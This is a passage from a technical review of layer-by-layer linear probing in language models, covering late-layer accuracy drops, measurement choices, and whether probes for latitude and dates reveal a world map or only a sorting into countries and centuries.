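A second study shows that a linear probe can also do well at the output. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented a city of 100 by 100 kilometers with 1,024 named points. They further trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on sentences that give the distance and compass bearing from one point to another but never mention coordinates. Then they fed the model single names, fitted probes to the last hidden state for 90% of the points, and tested them on the other 10%.

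A linear probe reached an R² of 0.97 for the east–west coordinate and 0.99 for the north–south one, with a mean error of 5.0 kilometers. A nonlinear probe reached 1.00 for both, with a mean error of 1.2 kilometers. Before the extra training, R² was −0.01 and −0.10, so the model learned the map from the sentences in that training.

Xia and colleagues measured only the last layer, so their result does not show whether an earlier layer would have scored higher. Their setup also makes it easy for coordinates to stay readable through the last layer. Each point's name is a single special token, so the token embedding can hold its coordinates from layer 0, and the blocks only have to preserve them. The location of "Fenway Park", by contrast, becomes readable only after many blocks.

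Another result from the same city shows how a late fall in accuracy could depend on the probe. Xia and colleagues trained the model on descriptions of shortest routes, then probed for the current position after each step of a route. At the last layer, a nonlinear probe scored 0.99 for both coordinates, with a mean error of 3.0 kilometers, while a linear probe scored only 0.68 and 0.69, with a mean error of 18.7 kilometers. If they had also fitted linear probes at earlier layers and found higher scores, accuracy would have fallen by the last layer even though the position was still in the vector, mostly in a form that a linear probe could not use.

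### Making room for the next token

The most common explanation for a drop in accuracy is that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token. Nearly every direction in the final vector changes the scores of some possible next tokens. If a place's latitude is little help in predicting the next word, a large latitude component slightly distorts the prediction, so training favors removing it or adding much larger components that matter more. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark describe a version of this idea, a last stage in which the model removes what no longer helps the prediction.

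*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) gives overspecialization on next-token prediction as one reason why final layers do worse on new tasks. However, it offers this explanation as background to a method for choosing layers and does not test it there. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a paper on how well language models match brain activity, provides more direct support. It summarizes an analysis of multilingual models in which the similarity between different languages grew until about three-quarters of depth and then declined. It interprets this to mean that the first and last layers handle what is specific to one language and the layers between them handle meaning. Specialization would produce this pattern, because a model needs different information to write a French word than to write its English equivalent.

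The results for years in Li and colleagues' experiments also fit this pattern. Near the output of the Qwen models, the distance measured from 2025 stayed readable but the plain distance did not, although both labels came from the same prompt and token. The distance from 2025 was also the better predictor of the rating the model was about to give.

Xia and colleagues also compared two ways of training on their invented city. In the main version, every token counted toward the training loss, including the names. In the other, the model saw questions and answers, and only the answers counted. The second model predicted distances between unseen pairs more accurately, with a mean error of 0.003% against 0.11%. But R² for the two coordinates in the last hidden state dropped from 1.00 for both to 0.46 and 0.53, even with a nonlinear probe. Xia and colleagues attribute the drop to the names no longer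 contributing to the loss.

That comparison shows that the training objective at a token affects what is readable there at the output. It is weaker evidence that the last layers specialize in predicting the next token in particular. In the sentences used, the word after a name is often "to" or "is", which a model can predict without knowing any coordinates, yet coordinates were easy to read from the first model's final vectors. The two runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and text format.

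### Compression

Another proposal is that late layers compress the activations into fewer directions and lose detail. Skean and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Layer by Layer* to explain why some intermediate layer beat the final one on nearly every text task they tried. In their account, intermediate layers have already discarded low-level noise but have not yet compressed away information that a task needs.

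Hoang and colleagues measured compression with the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations really use:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Here pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values, which is roughly the share of the total spread along the k-th principal direction. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, it is about 2.6.

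The transformers compressed little, keeping on average 87% of their peak effective rank at the output, compared with 55% for the state-space models. The trained transformers also had a higher average output rank than the same networks with random weights, under all three ways of drawing those weights.

The differences between the transformers are evidence against the compression account. Qwen2.5-32B kept only 63% of its peak rank, by far the lowest share of the six, but its classifier lost just 0.3 and 4.9 percentage points of accuracy on the two tasks. GPT-Neo-1.3B kept 96.5%, the highest share, and lost 27.6 and 35.7 points. Results from two models of a different design are also evidence against the account. On the key–value task, Mamba2 and a version of it with some attention layers both kept only about a tenth of their peak rank, yet the final classifier was right 55% of the time in one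 and 91% in the other.

One result does favor compression. In each of the six transformers, layers with higher effective rank tended to give higher accuracy on the key–value task, with rank correlations from 0.31 to 0.85. But any two quantities that rise and then fall with depth would correlate this way.

Compression doesn't necessarily hurt a probe, because a probe uses only a few directions. A classifier for 11 positions depends on at most 10 directions, and a probe for latitude and longitude depends on two. Thousands of other directions could collapse without changing either probe's score. Hoang and colleagues also computed effective rank over the tokens of one long text, while a geographic probe needs variation between place names, which could shrink or grow independently of that rank.

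Narrow activations also occur at the wrong depth to explain a fall in the last layers. Batra and colleagues cite work that finds a "compression valley" in the middle layers of language models, where Gurnee and Tegmark's accuracy curves are highest. If narrow activations were enough to ruin a probe, accuracy would dip in the middle layers and recover at the end.

### Larger activations

Every block adds to the residual stream, so its vectors tend to get longer with depth. This may partly explain why Nikolaou and colleagues found that the vectors for different prompts move apart. The concern is that a latitude component of fixed size becomes a tiny part of the longer vector.

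Growth by the same factor for every name does not reduce the accuracy of a well-tuned ridge probe. Multiplying all the activations by c changes the probe's predictions in the same way as dividing the penalty λ by c², so choosing λ separately at each layer, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, cancels the effect. A researcher who used one λ at every layer would penalize the late layers too little. If the vectors grew tenfold, the penalty would in effect be a hundred times weaker, and a probe with few training examples could overfit and lose accuracy for reasons unrelated to the model.

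Uneven growth is more of a problem. If two places are both at latitude 40 degrees, but the vector for one grows 10% more than average and the vector for the other 10% less, a linear formula would read their latitudes as 44 and 36. It cannot correct this because it cannot divide by a vector's length. The final rescaling step in many models does divide by length, which could help or hurt depending on whether the latitude component grew in proportion to the rest of the vector.

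The evidence for this explanation is mostly such arithmetic. The studies of late falls above do not compare vector length with probe score for each name, which would settle the question. Hoang and colleagues note that their two measures of how much activations change between layers both grow with the size of the activations, so they use the ratio of the two to remove that effect. The ratio describes how smoothly activations change from layer to layer and does not explain any drop in accuracy.

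### Information that moves to later tokens

Geva and colleagues found that later tokens read facts from the end of a name in the middle and upper layers. Attention adds a weighted sum of information from earlier tokens to the later token's vector and subtracts nothing from the source, so this reading does not itself make the fact harder for a probe to find on the name. The location disappears from "Park" only if a later block erases or obscures it there. Once the location has been copied, keeping it at "Park" may no longer help the model's prediction, since no later block has to read it from that token.

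In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) hid a fact in a long text, asked about it at the end and trained a classifier on the last token of the question at every layer of several small models. In an ordinary transformer, the classifier's accuracy grew steadily through the middle layers. In hybrids that alternate full attention with forms that need less computation, such as attention restricted to a short window, accuracy rose almost only at the full-attention layers, and some of these other layers lowered it. The experiment shows fairly precisely at which layers information about the fact reaches the last token, but not what happens at the token where the fact appeared.

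Information moving to later tokens cannot explain the fall in accuracy that Hoang and colleagues found. They probed the last token of the prompt, and a model that reads from left to right can move information only to later tokens. This also rules out the explanation for a prompt that is just a name, such as "Fenway Park", unless the blocks learned in training to clear names in the late layers whether or not any words follow.

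### Can both sets of results be right?

Laying the studies side by side suggests that the last layers treat a property differently depending on whether the coming text depends on it.

| Study | What the probe predicts | What the prompt leads up to | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Positions in a puzzle | One option from a list | Sharp fall, except perhaps in the base model |
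| Hoang and colleagues | Where in the prompt the answer is | The answer itself | Large falls in small transformers, almost none in two larger ones on the key–value task |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen models | Plain distance between two years | A similarity rating | Sharp fall |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen models | Distance measured from 2025 | A similarity rating that depends on it | Near its peak |
| Chu and colleagues | Coordinates of a described spot | The coordinates | Lowest error near the output |
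| Xia and colleagues | Coordinates of a named point | Nothing in particular | High at the last layer, the only one tested |
| Godey and colleagues | Coordinates of a named place | The rest of a question | Last layer generally best |

Specialization for the next token is the only one of the four explanations that fits both the falls and the late gains. It predicts that accuracy falls once the model has used a property to reach its answer and no longer needs it, as with the position of a pair in a list, and rises late when the property is the answer, as with coordinates after "is at". Compression, larger activations and moved information would all lower accuracy in the late layers whatever the label, so they don't explain Chu and colleagues' result or the results for the two measures of distance between years.

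This conclusion is an inference from studies that differ in their models, labels and probes, and none of them varied only the next word. It also depends on the additive argument to explain the last two rows of the table, where coordinates stay readable even though they have little to do with the next word. The simplest reading is that a property stays readable by default, and that late blocks damage it only when the directions that carry it interfere with the prediction. The larger transformers in Hoang and colleagues' study may lose less because their longer vectors leave more room for components that aren't needed to predict the next token, but those models also had different training data.

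Gurnee and Tegmark found that asking for the latitude and longitude before a name made little or no difference to their probe scores. This is weak evidence against this account, because they probed the last token of the name, where the next token was still not a coordinate. A better test would use two prompts that end at the same kind of token, one just before the location of a landmark such as Fenway Park and the other just before its year of opening, and fit a linear probe for latitude at every layer of both. If specialization is the cause, probe accuracy should be similar for the two prompts through the middle layers and differ near the output.

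## How much does the curve depend on how it is measured?

Before fitting a probe, a researcher must choose which vectors inside a block to save, at which token, and how to write the label as a number. After fitting, they must choose which layer to call the best. Any of these choices can move the peak of a layer curve, and some can produce a peak where the model has only a plateau.

### Which vector inside the block

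Nearly all the curves described so far come from the residual stream after each block, but a block computes other vectors along the way. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, saved eight outputs per block: one from the attention step, three from inside the feed-forward step, the residual stream after each of the two additions, and one from each of the two normalization layers, which rescale the vector before attention and before the feed-forward step.

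The study ran more than 144,000 linear probes, over 54,000 of them on nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. These probes classified texts in 24 tasks covering 31 languages, and each took as input the average of the vectors at all of a text's tokens.

In eight of the nine models, the best vector was the output of the second normalization layer, which rescales the residual stream before the feed-forward step. The finished residual stream was never the best. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families, averaging 60%. Odonnat and colleagues therefore recommend reading the output of the second normalization layer at 60% of depth.

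| What the probe reads | Average gain over the last layer's residual stream |
|---|---|
| Residual stream at 60% of depth | 0.5 points |
| Second normalization layer at 60% of depth | 2.4 points |
| Best combination of vector and depth for each model | 2.9 points |

The fixed recommendation recovers 86.0% of the gain from the best combination, while picking the best residual-stream layer for each model recovers only 39.3%. The first figure is probably a little optimistic for new tasks, because Odonnat and colleagues chose the vector and depth from the same test scores used to calculate it. Gurnee and Tegmark also tabulated results at 60% depth, but for the residual stream at a single token, so the agreement is not evidence for or against that choice of depth.

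Probes may do better on the rescaled copy because rescaling evens out the lengths of the vectors, which a linear probe cannot do. Rescaling also stops a few tokens with very long vectors from dominating an average over the text. This second advantage would not apply to a probe that reads only one token, such as "Park" in "Fenway Park".

Fine-tuning a model on the task can move the peak as well. In a vision model, Odonnat and colleagues found that probe accuracy peaked at intermediate layers when the images differed substantially from the original training data. After they fine-tuned the model on those images, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layers. This may partly explain why Chu and colleagues found the lowest error near the output of their fine-tuned models.

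### Which token

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) located the best layer for each of 617 combinations of model, dataset, way of reading the text and type of probe. The best layer fell in the first third of the layers in 29.7% of cases, in the middle third in 22.7% and in the last third in 47.6%. These shares depended heavily on which vector the probe read.

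| What the probe reads | Cases | Peak in first third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A special summary token (CLS) | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| The last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| The average over all tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| A combination of two sentences | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

Some of this difference comes from the tasks, because Batra and colleagues used plain averaging only for sorting single texts into categories, where early peaks are common anyway. It is fairer to compare the same models on this one kind of task. Sentence-embedding models with an encoder and a decoder had their best layer at a median relative depth of 0.08 when the probe read the average and 0.83 when it read the last token, with 12 cases for each median.

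Most of the models are small, with 66 to 581 million parameters, and the four ordinary left-to-right transformers appear only in multiple-choice tasks. The shares are therefore weak evidence about where a probe for latitude should peak in Llama-2. They suggest, however, that a curve from averaged vectors, such as the one Chen and colleagues published for cities, is hard to compare with a curve from the last token. In a left-to-right model, an average over "Fenway Park" would include the vector at "Fen", which cannot reflect the rest of the name.

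The token also matters when the probe reads only one, as with the better scores for headlines at an added full stop.

### Which tasks go into the average

Studies of layer quality often average over several tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the curve. In Batra and colleagues' data, 42.2% of the peaks for text classification fell in the first third of the layers, compared with 13.4% for sentence similarity. Among models trained to fill in missing words, an early layer came within 0.01 of the best score in 60.4% of classification tasks and 3.1% of similarity tasks.

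Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two embedding models on a standard set of text tasks. For classification, retrieval and sentence similarity, performance rose through the early layers, fell or stagnated at about 40% to 60% of depth, and recovered near the output. The best scores usually came from the last few layers, though not always from the final one. Performance on reranking search results stayed flat across layers, and performance on clustering rose noisily, so averaging over all the tasks would produce a shallower dip than most of them show individually.

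This is hard to reconcile with Odonnat and colleagues' results. Both studies scored Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models on text classification, but Odonnat and colleagues find the best depth about where Rizwan and colleagues find a valley. Odonnat and colleagues read a normalized vector, left special tokens out of their averages, and used multilingual tasks. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. It is also unclear whether either result applies to places, since none of the tasks requires a fact about a named thing. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for places are already close to their maximum at the depth where Rizwan and colleagues find the valley.

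### Why the best layer on a plateau is arbitrary

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) shows that a reported peak can mean little. Aiersilan gave three models questions paired with answers, half of them false, and fitted probes at every layer to tell the true answers from the false ones. The score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each of the four test sets had 400 items. The table gives the best layer for the linear probe, then for a nonlinear one.

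| Test set | AUROC at the peak | Llama 3.1 (32 blocks) | Mistral (32 blocks) | Qwen2.5 (28 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904 to 0.925 | 13, 14 | 16, 16 | 19, 19 |
| HaluEval | 0.997 to 0.998 | 15, 15 | 18, 18 | 19, 25 |
| FEVER | 0.921 to 0.960 | 17, 17 | 14, 15 | 20, 21 |
| Synthetic | 0.998 to 1.000 | 32, 28 | 18, 20 | 17, 18 |

Llama's linear peak is at layers 13 to 17 on the first three sets and at layer 32, the last, on the synthetic set of simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. Several late layers reach 1.000 on the synthetic set, so the choice among them is arbitrary, as Aiersilan notes. The peak at layer 32 therefore doesn't suggest that Llama handles capitals at its output.

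Changing the type of probe has the same effect. In nine of the twelve combinations, the linear and nonlinear peaks are at most one layer apart. The two large shifts, of four and six layers, both occur where the scores are almost perfect. For Qwen on HaluEval, the peak moves from layer 19 to layer 25, but the score rises by only 0.001. A test set of 80 answers, half of them true, has 1,600 pairs of a true and a false answer, so a gain of 0.001 amounts to about two pairs.

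Accuracy could still show differences between layers where AUROC has reached its maximum. At the layer where Llama's linear probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the synthetic set, it classified only 93.3% of the answers correctly, because AUROC does not depend on where the cutoff between true and false is set.

A plateau below the ceiling has the same problem, and its top score is also too high. Suppose 16 layers have the same true R² and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The top score then exceeds the true value by about 0.018 on average. In practice, the layers are tested on the same names, so their errors are correlated and the excess is smaller.

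### Choosing the layer on separate data

A researcher can remove this excess by splitting the names into three sets. They fit the probes on the training names, pick the layer that scores best on the validation names, and report only that layer's score on the test names. The choice of layer may still be arbitrary, but it no longer inflates the reported score.

Aiersilan set aside 10% of each dataset for validation, but appears to have picked the best layers from test scores. Validation would not have helped much, because 40 answers give only about 400 positive-negative pairs, and a single pair moves AUROC by 0.0025. The geographic datasets are large enough for a validation set, since a tenth of the world places is almost 4,000 names. Related places would have to stay in the same set, whether training, validation or test, as they do in Gurnee and Tegmark's training and test sets.

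Choosing a layer without labels also avoids choosing it on the test set. Batra and colleagues score each layer by the spread of its activations, with a mild preference for layers at about 80% of depth. Among encoders, the chosen layer was one of the three best in 51.7% of cases, compared with 38.9% for the last layer. For left-to-right transformers, it improved on the last layer by only 0.11 points.

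### What random labels show

How much a probe can memorize may also change from layer to layer. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this. Their example is predicting parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. They then computed

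selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

| Layer and probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Layer 1, nonlinear | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Layer 2, linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The nonlinear probe is 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, but it can also memorize much more. For layer curves, the comparison between layers matters more. Probes are more accurate at layer 1 but more selective at layer 2, probably because they can recognize individual words more easily at layer 1. Rizwan and colleagues found that this ease also varies with depth in current models, where a linear probe identified the input token best in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, with a partial recovery later.

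Pimentel and colleagues object that the best model for a control task is a pure memorizer that guesses the most common tag for any new word, so the task looks little like natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity was misleading. A prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had shown the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the random tags depend on word identity, which the model's vectors encode, so the score does not come from the probe alone.

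The original control recipe also doesn't carry over directly to places, because each place name occurs only once. If each name got its own random latitude, the latitudes of the test names would be unpredictable, and the control score would be about zero at every layer. A more useful control would give every name ending in "Park" one random latitude and every name ending in "County" another. Its curve would show how well a probe at each layer can score by recognizing the last word.

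Perhaps nobody has published selectivity by layer for places or dates. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for memorization in other ways, such as by training probes with fewer weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how a layer-by-layer control could work. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning recovers the right answer, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. For each task and layer, control probes learn either one random label per position in the reasoning or the real labels shuffled within each position. All 50 probes at the main layers had positive selectivity against the shuffled labels, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

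### How the label is written

A fact can be easy or hard for a linear probe to predict depending on the numbers used to represent it. Longitude is a clear example because it jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific. Two islands on the equator at 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are about 220 kilometers apart, but their labels differ by 358 degrees. A probe that cannot tell them apart does best by predicting the average, 0 degrees, which is on the opposite side of the world.

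Three-dimensional coordinates avoid the jump. With the Earth's radius as the unit, they are

x = cos(latitude) · cos(longitude)

y = cos(latitude) · sin(longitude)

z = sin(latitude)

Fenway Park becomes (0.24, −0.70, 0.67). The two islands become (−1.00, 0.02, 0) and (−1.00, −0.02, 0), which are nearly identical, as they should be.

A blog post, *There is a globe in your LLM*, fits linear probes for these three coordinates to Gurnee and Tegmark's world places, using the last token of each bare name at 70% of the depth of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On held-out places, the predicted points were on average 535 miles (about 860 kilometers) from the true ones, measured in a straight line through the Earth. The post leaves out about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country, which makes the task easier than Gurnee and Tegmark's. It covers one depth and gives no matching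 error for latitude and longitude, so the effect of this coding on the layer curve is still unknown.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that also searches for the best coding. It represents a date by flexible smooth curves and looks for those that a linear formula can best predict from the activations. For works released between 1950 and 2020, at layer 16 of the smallest Llama-2, each fitted curve has its own test R². Applied at every layer, this method would give several curves of R² against layer for release dates, and they might level off at different layers.

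### What a comparable curve needs

Two layer curves are comparable only if readers can see where they differ in method. A published curve should therefore come with the following:

- The number of blocks and the numbering of the layers. Odonnat and colleagues count the first block as 0, so their 60% in a 32-block model is the 19th block.
- The vector, the token and the surrounding text. If the probe reads an average, readers need to know whether it includes special tokens.
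- The type of probe, the number of training examples and the penalty, including whether the researcher tuned it separately at each layer.
- The coding of the label and its variance on the test items. Chen and colleagues plot a regression loss, and a reader can convert a mean squared error to R² only by dividing it by that variance.
- The scores as numbers, with their spread over several random splits, and the whole range of layers within a stated margin of the best. Batra and colleagues use a margin of 0.01.
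- The data on which the researcher chose any layer that the text singles out.
- The curves for random labels and for an untrained copy of the model, fitted in the same way. A rise that also appears in either of these is not evidence of what the model has learned.

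## Does the probe find a map, or a sorting into countries and centuries?

A latitude probe can score very well using only information about which country each place is in. Suppose a dataset has three places in a southern country, at latitudes 9, 10 and 11, and three in a northern country, at 49, 50 and 51. The activations contain one feature for each country and nothing else. The best probe predicts 10 for every southern place and 50 for every northern one. Its squared errors add up to 4, while always guessing the mean of 30 gives 2,404, so R² is 1 − 4/2,404, or about 0.998. Yet the probe's predictions don't show which of two places in the same country is farther north.

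A second probe might predict 5, 10 and 15 for the southern places and 45, 50 and 55 for the northern ones. It puts all six in the right order but exaggerates the distances, so its R² is 0.973, lower than that of the probe that recovers only the country.

R² does not capture how well the probes order places within a country here. To measure that, a researcher can subtract each country's average from the true latitudes and from the predictions, then correlate what is left. The second probe scores 1, while the first counts as 0 because its predictions have no variation left after the subtraction.

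R² could rise through the first half of a model because the vectors come to reflect the right country, a more exact position, or both, and a plot of R² by layer doesn't show which.

### Leaving out whole countries

If the activations held only country features, a probe fitted without any Norwegian places would have no weight for the Norway feature and could not place Norwegian towns. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by fitting a series of probes, each without one country, state, borough, century, decade or year, and scoring each probe on the block left out. In a second series, they left out one type of item at a time, such as natural landmarks or books. The table shows the proximity errors for the largest Llama-2, where 0.5 is chance and lower is better.

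| Dataset | Block | Block in training | Block left out | Type in training | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Art and entertainment | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
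| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for places in an unseen country is more than double the usual error, though still well below 0.5. In New York, the probes do only a little better than chance on an unseen borough. Larger models do not reliably place unseen countries better. The error is 0.170 for the smallest Llama-2, 0.156 for the middle and 0.164 for the largest, even though R² on the ordinary test set rises steadily with size.

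When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, the unseen countries tended to lie in the right direction from the center of the data but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model has learned its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into degrees. But they said the result does not fully rule out yes-or-no features, because the model could have a hierarchy of them that doesn't follow national borders. For example, a feature shared by places in Sweden, Denmark and Norway would put Norway in the right part of the world even if the probe's training set had no Norwegian places.

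The comparison with 0.5 also favors the probe. A probe that put every unseen place at the average of the training places would do better than random for countries near that average. The paper's tables give no figure for such a probe, so we don't know how much of the gap between 0.164 and 0.5 requires any geographic information.

The probe does much better on dates in this test, but the test is easier for dates. With the 15th century left out, the probe is still trained on the 14th and 16th, and only has to place the missing figures somewhere between them.

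The tests on types of item check whether a model stores the latitudes of cities along one direction and those of lakes along another. The probes mostly carry over from one type to another. On art and entertainment, the error rises from 0.159 to 0.271, but the rank correlation stays high. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the errors to songs, films and books being distributed differently over the years. These tests can't show whether the probe sorts by country, since a feature for Norway would work equally well for Norwegian lakes and cities.

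Another way to stop a probe from learning geography from its labels is to give it almost no labels. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues, 2026) takes the output vectors of commercial text-embedding models and defines an axis from a few opposite examples, such as the earliest and latest texts in a collection. It then ranks the other texts by their position along that axis, and reports that the ranking recovers meaningful chronological and spatial structure. So few examples can't supply the locations of 150 countries, but the order might still come from vocabulary, which texts from the same period share.

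### Marcus's objection

Marcus accepted the probe results but denied that they show a map. He argued that people mention Dallas and Austin in sentences about Texas, and Chicago and Milwaukee in sentences about the Great Lakes, so a method that tracks which words occur together will roughly recover where cities are. Researchers had shown this with much simpler methods in 2009 and 2017, and he doubted that language models did any better. He also pointed out that the published map places dozens of cities in the Atlantic Ocean, a mistake that no person with a map would make.

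The computer scientist Ernie Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed taking a North American city that the probe places in the Atlantic and asking the model how far it is from a city that the probe places correctly. He was willing to bet at long odds that the answer would not reflect the Atlantic position, which he would count as evidence that the model doesn't use the map. He also noted that the probe's longitude never wraps around.

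The Atlantic cities are weaker evidence than they seem, because ridge regression would produce them even from sensible activations. Boston, Massachusetts is at 71 degrees west, and the English Boston it was named after is at 0 degrees. If a vector leaves the two equally likely, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is halfway between them, in the Atlantic, so the model need not represent a city there. Davis's point about longitude concerns the labels, which *There is a globe in your LLM* replaced with three-dimensional coordinates. His main point, that the model may not use the positions, still stands, and only interventions on the model can show whether it does.

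Fitting the same probe to the older methods' vectors can directly test whether language models do better than those methods.

### The same probe on static word vectors

Elan Barenholtz of Florida Atlantic University made this comparison in *World Properties without World Models*. He used the world places and historical figures from Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets, with the same split into training and test names. The probe's inputs were static word embeddings from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText instead of activations. Each collection has one vector of 300 numbers per word, and the vector for a name is the average over its words. No network processes the name, so the probe's accuracy can come only from which other words tend to occur with the words in the name.

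He also fitted probes to Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, including layer 0, which Gurnee and Tegmark had left out. For the table below, he chose the layer that did best on validation data. This was layer 24 of 32 in every case except Pythia on historical figures, where it was layer 28. The last column gives the within-country correlation for latitude.

| What the probe reads | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death | Ordering within countries |
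|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Pythia-2.8B, layer 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B, average input embedding | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| Pythia-2.8B, chosen layer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 0 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B, average input embedding | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
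| Llama-2-7B, chosen layer | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Across the three collections, static word vectors explain 50% to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42% to 57% of the variance in year of death. Llama-2-7B does far better, so Marcus was wrong to doubt that language models improve on the older techniques. Llama's activations still score 0.86 on latitude when reduced to 300 principal components, so the length of the vectors doesn't explain the gap.

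On latitude, the probe of Llama-2-7B already reaches an R² of 0.49 at layer 0, before any transformer block has run. This is surprising, since the vector there is only the embedding of the name's last token. But that token is probably a fair clue to the country in this dataset, which includes American counties and British railway stations.

Averaging the input embeddings of all the name's tokens shows how much of the rise could come from just bringing the pieces together. For latitude, averaging adds 0.04 to the score at layer 0, about a tenth of the total rise. For year of death it adds 0.21, nearly half, probably because a first name such as "Blanche" is a better clue to the century than the end of a surname. Averaging loses word order and any meaning the pieces have only in combination, so these are low estimates of what assembling the name contributes.

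Barenholtz probed ten layers of each model, but his tables cover only layer 0, the chosen layer and layer 19, too few to trace a curve across layers. The reported scores are consistent with a plateau. For Llama-2-7B, R² for both coordinates is 0.89 at layer 19 and 0.88 at layer 24, though the test sets were drawn differently. An earlier version of the study gave higher scores for static vectors, 0.71 to 0.87 according to MPCR Lab's *New Paper*, an announcement by Barenholtz's laboratory. The current version omits the set of 272 cities used in the earlier one.

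The static vectors also show what kind of word carries the signal. For 15,923 common words, Barenholtz correlated each word's similarity to the place names with the places' coordinates. Names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred". Names of western places are closer to "purdue" and "baylor", which are American universities, and names of southern places are closer to words like "dengue". The correlations reach 0.45, although none of these words is a coordinate.

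### Vectors for a place that is already identified

Averaging word vectors gives every place named City Hall the same vector, whereas a language model may identify which place a name refers to. To separate the effect of identifying the referent from the associations themselves, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has one static vector per Wikipedia article. Training fits each article's vector to the words around links to that article and to the articles it is linked with. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the figures, and the table compares all methods on those items only.

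| What the probe reads | R², latitude / longitude | Median error | R², year of death | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average over the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector of the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
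| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Knowing which article a name belongs to raises the latitude score from 0.61 to 0.79, without any computation on the name. The article vectors match Pythia on coordinates and are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B on year of death.

The article vectors match Pythia on R², but Pythia's median error is less than half theirs. R² depends on squared errors, so a few large misses can lower it a lot. Pythia probably places most names fairly accurately and a few on the wrong continent, while the article vectors place nearly everything roughly right. A reader comparing the two maps would probably prefer Pythia's.

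The article vectors also have an advantage over any language model, because the researcher specifies which place or person each name refers to. Like the lists of places, they come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz uses them to show that fixed associations can support this much decoding, and says they are not a fair competitor to the transformer.

### Inside countries and centuries

The toy example suggests using as a benchmark a predictor that is told each item's true country or century and always answers with that group's average. On the real data, this predictor reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude, 0.97 for longitude and 0.996 for year of death. These are the shares of the variance that lie between countries or centuries. Any improvement in R² on these datasets must therefore come mostly from finding the right country or century, whatever the model contains.

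Within countries, the probe's predictions from Llama-2-7B correlate with true latitude at 0.35 and true longitude at 0.23. For the dates of historical figures within a century, the correlation is 0.12. Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country. This removed all ordering within countries, yet R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93. He concludes that Llama's advantage over static vectors lies mostly in coarse sorting, which richer word associations would be expected to improve.

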